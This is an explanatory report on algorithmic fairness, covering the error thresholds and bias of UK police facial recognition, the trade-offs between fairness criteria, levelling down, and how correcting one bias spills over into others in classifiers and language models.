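|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
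| Share of arrests | 1% | 7% | 1% | 9% | 13% | 69% |
| Share of false matches, equal searches | 20% | 19% | 37% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of false matches, searches in proportion to arrests | 4% | 27% | 9% | 16% | 14% | 29% |

Changing the mix of searches, with the same software, cut Black women's share of false matches from 37% to 9% and raised White men's from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of photographs can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

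The algorithm's bias still matters. In the arrest-based example, Black and Asian people were the subject of about 17% of searches but made up 56% of the false matches. The arrests themselves were also skewed. Black people made up 4% of the population in the 2021 census but nearly 10% of these arrests, so searches that follow the same pattern reflect whatever caused that difference.

The laboratory used a database with equal numbers from each group, but if the national database resembled recent arrests, it would contain nearly 70 White men for every Black woman. Searches return more false matches for groups with more entries, so the gap per search would probably be smaller than the laboratory measured.

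### The replacement and the inspection

The laboratory has also tested new software that the Home Office bought from IDEMIA. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reports settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because even with the old software, the gap in false positives at 0.85 was too small to reach significance. It also matters which setting the police will use, because they gave up a less biased one before.

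Parliament's human rights committee asked the Home Secretary whether forces would have to keep to the unbiased settings. In an answer to Parliament that month, Jones (2026) said the Home Office does not issue guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets a threshold for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches.

The replacement software is also late. In December, Jones (2025) expected police to begin trials early in 2026, but by March the trials were still due "in the coming months". In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that forces could start adopting the new software in 2027. It also described the software as "without bias", a stronger claim than the earlier finding that unbiased settings exist.

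After the bias became public, the government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, the police watchdog, to examine how forces use these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. If the 74% is comparable with the earlier 56%, possible matches have become more common since the reversal.

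The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026, and they undermine the police's main defence. The news site Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

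A low threshold is defensible only if the people checking the results reliably reject false matches. The inspection shows that police cannot assume they do, though it does not show how often they fail.

Two of the inspectors' other findings suggest improvements that would not require a choice between groups. Some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Deleting them would prevent false matches to the people in those photographs, whatever the threshold.

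### The proposed law

On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards. Police technology would have to be independently tested for bias by age, sex and race, and forces would have to follow a legal code of practice. In extreme cases, the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a system.

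Compulsory testing would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the police already had the laboratory's findings when they made it. An outside body with access to those findings and the power to intervene might have prevented it. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plans but asks who will judge whether a particular use of the technology is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. Until the government answers the first question, the police will continue to choose the threshold.

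## What must be given up to equalise error rates?

Equal error rates are easy to achieve if the system doesn't have to be useful. A system that answers "no" to everyone satisfies equalised odds because it has a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100% in every group. Equalising the error rates of a useful system can mean giving up another fairness criterion, some accuracy, or good results for people the system used to serve well.

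### Why equal error rates conflict with predictive parity

Suppose a system judges N people from a group with base rate p. The group has pN actual positives, and the system finds all but the share it misses, the false negative rate (FNR). The number of correct "yes" answers is therefore

pN × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. For each correct "yes" there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is

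pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing this by the number of actual negatives, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to every system. Chouldechova used it to explain the dispute over COMPAS.

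In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% in A and 20% in B. The table shows three ways to keep two of the quantities equal between the groups.

| Kept equal | False positive rate, A / B | False negative rate, A / B | Correct share of "yes" answers, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negative rate | 20% / 5% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% |
| Both error rates | 10% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 89% / 67% |
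| PPV and false positive rate | 5% / 5% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 80% |

In the first row, the system finds 400 of the 500 positives in group A and raises 100 false alarms among the 500 negatives. In group B, it finds 160 of the 200 positives and raises 40 false alarms among the 800 negatives. A "yes" is correct 80% of the time in both groups, but a negative in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm. The second row satisfies equalised odds, but a "yes" is much less reliable in group B than in group A. In the third row, the false alarm rate and the reliability of a "yes" are equal across groups, but the system misses four-fifths of the positives in group A.

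In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If positive predictive values and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two, partly because the tool flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. No choice of threshold could have removed the whole gap while keeping positive predictive values equal.

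Chouldechova also calculates how such a gap could affect prison sentences. Suppose a court gives the maximum sentence to everyone rated high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With the rates in the first row, a minimum of one year and a maximum of three, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve an average of 3.6 months longer than their counterparts in group B.

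### The same conflict for probability scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positives, and so on for every other score.
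- Balance for the positive class: actual positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: actual negatives have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration is similar to predictive parity, and the two balance conditions are closely related to equal false negative and false positive rates. The theorem is that a system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

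A little algebra shows why. Let y be the average score of positives and x the average score of negatives, with both the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

py + (1 − p)x = p

which rearranges to

x = p(1 − y + x)

This has to hold for both groups. If their base rates differ, it can hold only when the bracket is zero, which makes x = 0 and y = 1. Every negative then has a score of 0 and every positive a score of 1, so the predictions are perfect.

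In the exceptional case where groups have equal base rates, a system can meet all three conditions without identifying who is more likely to be a positive. It only has to give everyone the base rate as their score.

A common reply to these theorems is that exact equality is unnecessary. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%. The first group could have a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of 20% and a PPV of 80%, while the second group could have 17%, 23% and 75%. The groups differ by no more than five percentage points on any of these measures, even though the system misclassifies about one person in five.

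A second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues limits this reply. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either predictions must get closer to perfect or base rates must get closer to equal. But the theorem still allows gaps of a few points in systems that are far from perfect. The conflict is sharper when base rates are further apart, as with the 50% and 20% in the table, and milder when predictions are better. If the PPV in that example rose to 95% and the false negative rate fell to 5%, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, a gap of less than four points instead of 15.

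The theorems also apply to people. A judge who estimated risks without any software would face the same conflict between the criteria.

### How to equalise the errors of a finished model

Hardt and colleagues introduced a method for achieving equalised odds without retraining. Each threshold gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate. Plotting these pairs for every threshold produces the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is higher when the score separates positives from negatives better. Equalised odds requires every group to be at the same point on this plot.

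Separate thresholds were enough in the earlier blood-test example because the test was equally informative in both groups. Their curves were therefore identical, and equalising error rates did not reduce accuracy. When a score is more informative for one group, the curves may not meet at any useful point. The method then moves that group below its own curve by making some of its decisions at random. It sets two thresholds for the group, accepts everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one and draws lots for those in between.

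Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each is positive. A system that gives only yes-or-no answers has false positive and false negative rates of 10% in group A and 20% in group B. If nothing can improve the answers for group B, the most accurate way to satisfy equalised odds is to pick a quarter of group A at random, ignore the system's answers for them and toss a coin. Group A's error rates become

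0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%

Accuracy in group A falls from 90% to 80%, and group B gains nothing.

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost to a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that covered four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender makes money on applicants who are at least 82% likely to avoid a serious default. The table shows how much of the maximum possible profit the lender would keep under each rule.

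| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The scores predicted default most accurately for white people. Equality of opportunity does not require equal false positive rates, so the lender can still use this accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default. Equalised odds does require them, so the lender has to judge every group as inaccurately as the one it finds hardest to predict. The researchers counted a default on any account, partly to make the differences easier to see. Such defaults are far more common than defaults on new loans, so the order of the percentages matters more than their exact values.

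Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds rightly puts the cost of poor predictions on the lender. If poor predictions for a small group reduce the lender's profit, the lender has a reason to collect better information about that group. With no fairness rule, it can ignore the problem and leave the group's creditworthy members without loans. However, in the same simulation equalised odds also hurt borrowers, by making loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid. They recommend the method only when better data and inputs are no longer an option.

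### When the recorded answers are biased

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with the recorded answers. If those answers are biased against a group, a model can score well by repeating the bias.

Suppose a company has records of 4,000 job applicants, 3,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of each group have strong applications, and 90% of those people would do the job well, compared with 10% of the rest. The best rule is to accept everyone with a strong application. But past assessors wrongly marked 60% of the good applicants from group B as bad.

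| Rule for group B | Mistakes according to the records | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applications | 340 | 100 |
| Reject everyone | 200 | 500 |

Rejecting everyone in group B is 80% accurate according to the records but only 50% accurate in reality, while the best rule is 66% accurate according to the records but 90% accurate in reality. Ordinary training on these records would produce a model that rejects everyone in group B, and testing it on labels with the same errors would seem to confirm that this was right.

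*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that a fairness constraint can sometimes prevent this. Equality of opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of recorded good applicants from each group. If it rejected everyone in group B, it would have to reject everyone in group A as well, and its mistakes there would rise from 300 to 1,500. The best rule satisfies the constraint because it accepts 90% of the recorded good applicants in each group. It also makes the fewest mistakes, as measured against the biased records, of any rule that satisfies the constraint, so training with the constraint finds it.

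Their proof covers two kinds of bias, which can occur together. Some records from group B may be missing, at different rates for positives and negatives, and some of its positives may carry a negative label. The proof requires the following:

- The best rule for each group accepts the same share of people and is wrong at the same rate, η. This means that the two groups have equal base rates.
- The best rule's mistakes are spread evenly, and the bias strikes at random among people with the same true label. Assessors must not, for example, reserve their prejudice for borderline cases.
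- The model can use group membership or infer it, and there is enough data for chance to play no part.
- Group A is large enough, and η is small enough, to satisfy the two inequalities below.

Let r be group B's share of the population, β₊ and β₋ the chances that a positive and a negative from group B stay in the data, and ν the chance that a remaining positive has the wrong label. The inequalities are

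(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first inequality ensures that rejecting everyone in both groups looks worse than the best rule, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. In the hiring example, the left side of the first inequality is 0.53, so it holds comfortably. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both inequalities hold however strong the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain.

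Equalised odds would fail in this example because it would rule out the best rule. Measured against the biased records, that rule has a false positive rate of 10% in group A and 40% in group B, since many good applicants from group B are labelled "bad". Demographic parity would allow the best rule, which accepts half of each group, but would fail if good applicants were missing from the records instead of mislabelled. For instance, if half of group B's good applicants were missing and applications revealed perfectly who was good, only a third of the remaining group B applicants would deserve acceptance, so a model forced to accept half of them would accept some bad applicants.

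Reweighting can correct for either missing records or wrong labels, but may fail when both occur. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group B are positives. If two-thirds of the negatives are missing and half of the positives are mislabelled, 400 records remain, with 100 marked positive. The recorded base rate is still a quarter, so a developer who compared it with group A's would see nothing to correct.

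*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and models, provided that the most accurate model of the chosen type is fair and robust.

The assumption of equal base rates is the hardest to check, because the biased records are usually the only evidence of those rates. Blum and Stangl think it is reasonable in some cases, such as when different groups commit a crime at similar rates but police arrest them for it at very different rates. If the groups' base rates differ, the fairness constraint could lead training away from the best rule.

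### Testing fairness methods on fair data

Researchers usually test fairness methods on data with the same bias as the training data. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) also tested them on fair data. They began with records of students at a Portuguese school and on two Open University courses, in which men and women passed at similar rates, and treated those results as the truth. They then made biased copies, lowering the male students' marks in some and removing certain students from others. They trained models on the biased copies, applied eight fairness methods and tested the results on both the biased and the original records.

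After the marks were lowered, which methods seemed to work often depended on whether they were tested on the biased records or the original ones. Three methods looked good on the biased records but lost a great deal of accuracy on the original ones: changing training labels to equalise pass rates, deleting the column for sex, and equalised-odds post-processing. The methods that did best on the original records looked poor on the biased ones. These methods changed only the model's least certain predictions, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other, until the groups had equal pass rates or equal true positive rates.

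On the original records, several methods improved both fairness and accuracy. Legast and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between the two disappears when the test data is fair. This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because they chose data in which the groups were nearly equal and then added an inequality. Removing that inequality brought the model closer to the truth. The experiment can't show what would happen where groups really differ, or where a model has better information about one group than another.

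It does show that the right method depends on the kind of bias, and that a developer who misjudges the source of the bias can add to it. Reweighting worked well when students were missing from the data. Changing labels to equalise pass rates made matters worse in that case, because it made some correct labels wrong. When the missing students were mostly men with low marks, the men who remained passed more often than the women. The method could only change men's fails to passes and women's passes to fails, so it increased the men's advantage and produced models that were unfair to women.

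Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020) describes a study that predicted medical outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. Fairness methods made error rates more similar across groups, but the predictions became less reliable. Label bias is less likely to explain this loss of reliability, because records of deaths are much harder to distort than an assessor's opinion of a job applicant. Readmissions, however, partly depend on who can get to a hospital.

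Whether equalising error rates actually reduces accuracy therefore depends largely on the labels. If the labels are a biased manager's ratings, measured accuracy may fall because the model reproduces less of the manager's bias, but if they are confirmed diagnoses, a fall probably means that more patients will get a wrong diagnosis.

### Levelling down

A drop in overall accuracy does not show which group lost accuracy. In the coin-toss example, group A bore the whole loss and group B did not benefit. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that such levelling down is a predictable result of how developers choose models.

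Suppose a screening system finds 90% of ill patients in one group and 70% in another. Equality of opportunity requires these rates to be equal but doesn't set their level, so 90% for both, 70% for both or anything in between would satisfy it. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. If the original model was already about as accurate as it could be for each group, the worse-served group has little room to improve, and the way to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy is often to make results worse for the other group.

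Levelling down may not occur if the search for the most accurate model fails, or if the model isn't flexible enough to treat the groups differently, so that a change for one group also changes results for the other. A third possibility is to add new information about the worse-served group, which changes what the most accurate model can do.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found that fairness methods made results worse for every group in experiments with image models, and narrowed the gap only because the best-served group lost most. They attribute this to large models' ability to fit the training pictures almost perfectly, which means a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on those pictures without learning anything that helps with new ones. Worst-group training failed in a similar way in models that had memorised their examples.

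### Gains and losses in tables of data

Experiments on tabular data about people have given different results. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks, which combined four kinds of model with five datasets on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. In 32 of the tasks, the groups differed by a single trait, such as sex. The table shows how often a method significantly changed a group's results in the 256 combinations of these 32 tasks with the eight methods.

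| Share who got a favourable answer | Advantaged group, fell / rose | Disadvantaged group, rose / fell |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | 52.0% / 7.4% | 64.1% / 3.1% |
| Those who deserved it | 50.8% / 7.4% | 55.5% / 4.3% |
| Those who did not | 45.7% / 6.6% | 60.9% / 2.7% |

The disadvantaged group usually gained and the advantaged group usually lost, which the researchers call a zero-sum pattern. In the other 12 tasks, where two traits divided people into four groups, the least favoured group also tended to gain and the most favoured to lose, while the second most favoured gained about as often as it lost.

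The gains and losses often did not cancel out, so "zero-sum" is a loose description. On average, reweighting raised the share of deserving people who got a favourable answer by 5.5 percentage points in the disadvantaged group and lowered it by 5.8 points in the advantaged group. FairSMOTE, which adds artificial records and removes labels it identifies as biased, raised the share by 8.1 points in the disadvantaged group and lowered it by 3.5 in the advantaged group. Equalised-odds post-processing produced a gain of only 2.5 points and a loss of 4.3. Some methods therefore achieve a much larger gain for each point lost. Group size also matters, because a one-point loss in a large group can affect more people than a gain of several points in a small one.

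The study counts any favourable answer as a benefit, even when the person did not qualify for it. That makes sense for a defendant who avoids detention, but less so for someone who gets a loan they can't repay.

The difference from the image experiments fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation. The models in the new study did not memorise their training data. They got 9% of it wrong on average, and each group's results changed similarly in the training and test data.

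Chen, Li and colleagues then tried to avoid the losses by applying MirrorFair, the most effective method, only to the disadvantaged group. In 28 of 32 tasks, overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied it to everyone; it was better in two and worse in two. The disadvantaged group kept its gains and the advantaged group lost nothing, but the gap between them was larger. The gap in favourable answers was significantly wider in 16 tasks and narrower in only one. This approach therefore scored worse on the usual fairness measures, even though it helped one group without hurting anyone in the other.

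It also required more favourable answers, whose overall share rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the method applied to everyone. A court can release an extra 1% of defendants without detaining others in their place, but an employer with a fixed 20 vacancies can give one group more places only by giving another group fewer.

### Which individuals bear the change?

Two models with the same accuracy and the same fairness score can treat the same person very differently. A lender could equalise approval rates by refusing some men it used to approve or by approving some women it used to refuse. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two equally accurate and equally fair models, one approving a third of applicants and the other two-thirds.

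Krco and colleagues then looked at real data. For each of five datasets, they trained an ordinary model and several fairer ones with similar accuracy and fairness scores, and recorded whose answers each fairer model changed. Of the people whose answer changed under at least one fairer model, fewer than 9% had it changed by every one. This measure is strict, because it excludes a person if even one model leaves their answer unchanged, and two of the models could overlap much more. The number of people affected also varied. On one dataset, methods for demographic parity changed the answers of between 18% and 48% of people.

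Even the same method could affect different people each time it ran. One method trains a second model to detect race from the first model's predictions. On the COMPAS data, it changed an average of 16.5% of predictions per run, but only 1.5% of people had their prediction changed in all ten runs. Some of this variation probably comes from retraining itself, since ordinary models trained on the same data also disagree about individuals. Another method, which adjusted only uncertain predictions after training, changed the same 13.6% of predictions every time.

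A defendant whom a new model moves from low-risk to high-risk because of a random setting has a reasonable complaint, even if the model is fairer on average. The original model's choices may also have been arbitrary, but that is little comfort to someone who would have stayed low-risk if the developers had run the program again. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing a stable method and checking whose ratings change before they use it. The choice of method is still arbitrary, because another stable method might have affected different people.

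Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, claim that every method they tested made outcomes worse for some people solely because of the fairness correction. Their results do not establish this, because they compared the corrected answers with the true labels, not with the original model's answers, and so counted mistakes that were already there. In their income data, the original model misclassified 15.7% of people, and equalised-odds post-processing raised this to about 20.5%. The net increase of nearly five points is a real loss of accuracy, but it is much smaller than the 16.7% of people listed as negatively affected.

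### When is equality worth a loss?

The case for accepting a loss is strongest when one group's advantage comes at another's expense. If an employer can identify good applicants from group A more accurately, it may fill most of its vacancies from that group and overlook equally good people in group B. Making the selection less favourable to group A gives someone in group B a job. If group A's earlier advantage came from biased ratings, the people who lose their places had no strong claim to them.

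A correct diagnosis for one patient does not usually prevent a correct diagnosis for another. If a hospital diagnosed some patients in group A by coin toss to match group B's higher error rate, group B's illnesses would be no easier to detect. Requiring equal error rates could give the hospital a stronger reason to improve its system for group B, but a regulator could apply the same pressure by setting a maximum error rate for every group, without making anyone's diagnosis worse in the meantime.

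Many cases trade one harm for another. When the British police raised their match threshold, they lost possible leads, but people in the database were better protected from false matches, and Black women benefited most. Because the worse-served group benefited, this was not levelling down. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which a fairness score does not measure.

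Some corrections require no sacrifice from other groups. Stanford HAI gives the example of a standard formula that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. Doctors typically prescribe statins when the estimate reaches 7.5%. The formula overestimates the risk for East Asian patients, so many doctors use a different cut-off for them. This spares some East Asian patients unnecessary treatment without changing anyone else's treatment.

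## Does reducing one bias make another worse?

Correcting one bias can change another that the developers were not targeting. This side effect, called spillover, can make the other bias worse or better. For example, a company that adjusts its hiring software to treat men and women alike may also widen or narrow the gap between Black and white applicants.

Reducing one bias can affect another for two main reasons. Everyone belongs to several groups at once, so changing how a model treats women also affects the racial groups those women belong to. Models also tend to represent related traits in overlapping ways, so changing how a model represents gender can alter how it represents religion.

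### Everyone belongs to several groups

Suppose hiring software screens 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women. The table shows the share of each group that it accepts, before any correction and after each of three possible ones. The software accepts 200 of the 400 applicants in every row.

| Version | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Largest gap between any two groups |
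|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Equal rates by sex | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 40 points | 40 points |
| Equal rates by sex and by race | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 60 points |
| Equal rates for all four groups | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction for sex accepts 20 more white women and 20 fewer Black men. It closes the gap between the sexes but doubles the gap between the races.

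Correcting for sex and race together closes both of those gaps, but Black women do worse than they did originally, and the largest gap between any two groups grows from 40 points to 60. A developer who checked the results only by sex and by race separately would miss this problem, which Kearns and colleagues (2018) call "fairness gerrymandering".

Some algebra shows why the two requirements are too weak. Let a, b, c and d be the acceptance rates for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Because the groups are the same size, equal rates for men and women mean that

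a + c = b + d

and equal rates for white and Black applicants mean that

a + b = c + d

Adding the equations gives a = d, and subtracting one from the other gives b = c. White men must therefore have the same rate as Black women, and white women the same rate as Black men. But the equations allow any difference between the two pairs, so the software could accept everyone in one pair and nobody in the other.

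The same problem affects error rates. If the percentages in the table were shares of qualified applicants, the third row would satisfy equality of opportunity for sex and for race, even though 80% of qualified white men and 80% of qualified Black women would be rejected.

Developers can avoid this by setting a requirement for every combination of traits, as in the last row. But ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and many include too few people to test reliably.

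### How often do corrections to classifiers spill over?

Chen, Sarro and colleagues tested 11 fairness methods in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), using five datasets about income, reoffending, credit card default and healthcare use. Each dataset recorded two sensitive traits, such as sex and race. The researchers corrected for one trait and measured how the gap for the other changed, using four kinds of model and three measures of fairness. This produced 120 comparisons per method, each averaged over 20 runs.

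The gap for the other trait widened in 57.5% of comparisons on average. This is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem, because a method with no real effect on the other trait would still widen the gap about half the time by chance. The gap widened by a large and statistically significant amount in 29.1% of comparisons on average, which is a better guide to harm.

The methods differed enormously. The last column of the table shows the largest gap between any two of the four combined groups after the researchers corrected for both traits at once.

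| Method | Other trait's gap widened | Widened by a large, significant amount | Largest gap narrowed when correcting for both traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% |
| MAAT | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% |
| META | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% |
| FairSMOTE | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Reject option classification | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% |

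Reweighting caused almost no measurable spillover, since chance alone would produce a figure close to 2.5%. Reject option classification caused a great deal of spillover. Like some of the methods Legast and colleagues tested, it changes uncertain predictions to favour the disadvantaged group. When the target is sex, many of the uncertain cases are white women and non-white men, who each belong to one favoured and one disadvantaged group. The method tends to accept more of the white women and reject more of the non-white men, as in the second row of the hiring example, so it widens the gap between races.

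FairSMOTE has a different problem. Its artificial records balance the data for one trait but can make it less balanced for the other.

Spillover was also less common when people advantaged on one trait tended to be advantaged on the other. The gap for the other trait widened in 33% to 41% of comparisons on the COMPAS data, but in 77% to 84% on the credit card data, where the two advantages were slightly less likely to occur together. This makes sense because if the same people had both advantages, correcting for one would correct for the other. But the two traits were almost unrelated in all five datasets, so other differences between the datasets may explain much of the pattern.

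Correcting for both traits at once narrowed the largest gap in about 64% of comparisons, averaged over the 11 methods. The most reliable method was MAAT, which combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness on each trait. It reduced the largest gap in error rates by 32% on average, while reject option classification increased it by 65%.

Adding a second trait had little effect on accuracy, which fell by 2.1% on average when the methods targeted one trait and 2.4% when they targeted both. The F1 score, which gives more weight to rare outcomes, fell by 0.8% with one trait and 1.7% with both. Chen, Sarro and colleagues therefore warn that a developer who checks only accuracy could miss part of the loss in performance.

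### Overlapping concepts in language models

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns each piece of text into a vector, as a face recogniser does with a photograph. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. Researchers can estimate that direction by comparing the vectors for phrases such as "He is" and "She is". They can then try to reduce gender bias by removing whatever part of the text's vector lies along it:

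h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the text's vector, v is the gender direction, with a length of 1, and h′ is the result. Suppose w is the direction for religion, also with a length of 1. The amount of "religion" in the new vector is

h′ · w = h · w − (h · v)(v · w)

Removing the gender component also changes the religion component unless the two directions are at right angles, which makes v · w zero. For instance, if v · w is 0.3 and the gender component is 10, removing gender shifts the religion component by 3.

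*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2026) suggests that such overlap comes from the training text. Western writing about religion often also discusses gender roles, ethnic identity and particular professions, so a model is unlikely to learn these as separate subjects.

Researchers tested for spillover in ten models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used four methods: removing a bias direction near the end of the model's calculations, removing it at each of the last five steps, editing some of the parameters, and prompting the model to give unbiased answers. They used each method against race, gender, religion and profession bias separately, for a total of 160 experiments, and measured all four biases after each one.

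The test was StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a model a sentence and three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, the continuations are that he doesn't speak English, that he went to college and is a teacher, and that dogs have funny tails. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of the two relevant continuations to the irrelevant one. The benchmark combines them as

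ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The combined score became significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 measurements of untargeted biases. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments, so interventions that did no significant harm to other biases by this measure often did not significantly reduce the targeted one either.

The combined score can fall even when a model stereotypes less. For example, a model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72. If a correction lowers the first two scores to 80 and 58, the combined score falls to 67.2. Part of the 31.5% is therefore damage to the model's general language ability. This also makes it hard to tell whether overlapping concepts caused the harm, since a crude intervention could damage that ability without involving any link between gender and religion.

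Judged by the stereotype score alone, the targeted bias fell in about 78 of the 160 experiments. Stereotyping on untargeted traits increased in 35 of those, so slightly less than half of the successful corrections had harmful spillover. Chand and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, which suggested that spillover is usually beneficial. In Chand and colleagues' experiments, the largest harmful change was nearly twice as large as the largest beneficial one.

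That harmful change was a 23-point rise in religious stereotyping after a correction for race. StereoSet has only 78 examples about religion, so the rise was a net change of 18 answers. The researchers also applied the two methods that remove a bias direction at full strength, to find out what side effects were possible. A developer would normally look for a strength that reduced the bias with less damage.

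### Steering individual features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) also found both harmful and helpful spillover in an earlier experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. Researchers had used an automated method to find millions of features, which are directions inside the model that tend to become active when a particular subject comes up. They chose 29 related to social bias and politics, then increased or decreased each one while the model answered multiple-choice questions.

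The subject that activates a feature is an unreliable guide to what the feature does. One feature was active when the text discussed gender bias. Raising it across the range of settings that left the model's abilities mostly intact increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature linked to opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by 3.9 points.

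But two features, which the researchers labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to reduce all nine kinds of social bias in the test. Increasing the second reduced the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. The estimates are noisy because the model answered each question only ten times, but they suggest that spillover can be useful when a correction acts on something many biases share.

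Training on many biases at once may work for a similar reason. *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment with LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Fine-tuning on examples covering many social concepts reduced its bias by 64%, compared with 30% for an existing dataset. The datasets may differ in other ways too, so the wider range of concepts might not explain the whole improvement.

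### When a correction goes too far

A correction can also overshoot and reverse the bias it was meant to remove. To show this, researchers need to compare the same model with and without the correction. Many reports of overshoot come only from finished models, where the cause is much harder to identify.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates. They used real résumés and changed only the details that indicated race or sex. When the prompts were short and included an instruction not to discriminate, four openly available models treated the groups almost equally, with gaps of less than two percentage points.

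The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, and kept the instruction. Gaps appeared in every model, all in favour of Black and female candidates. With details from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

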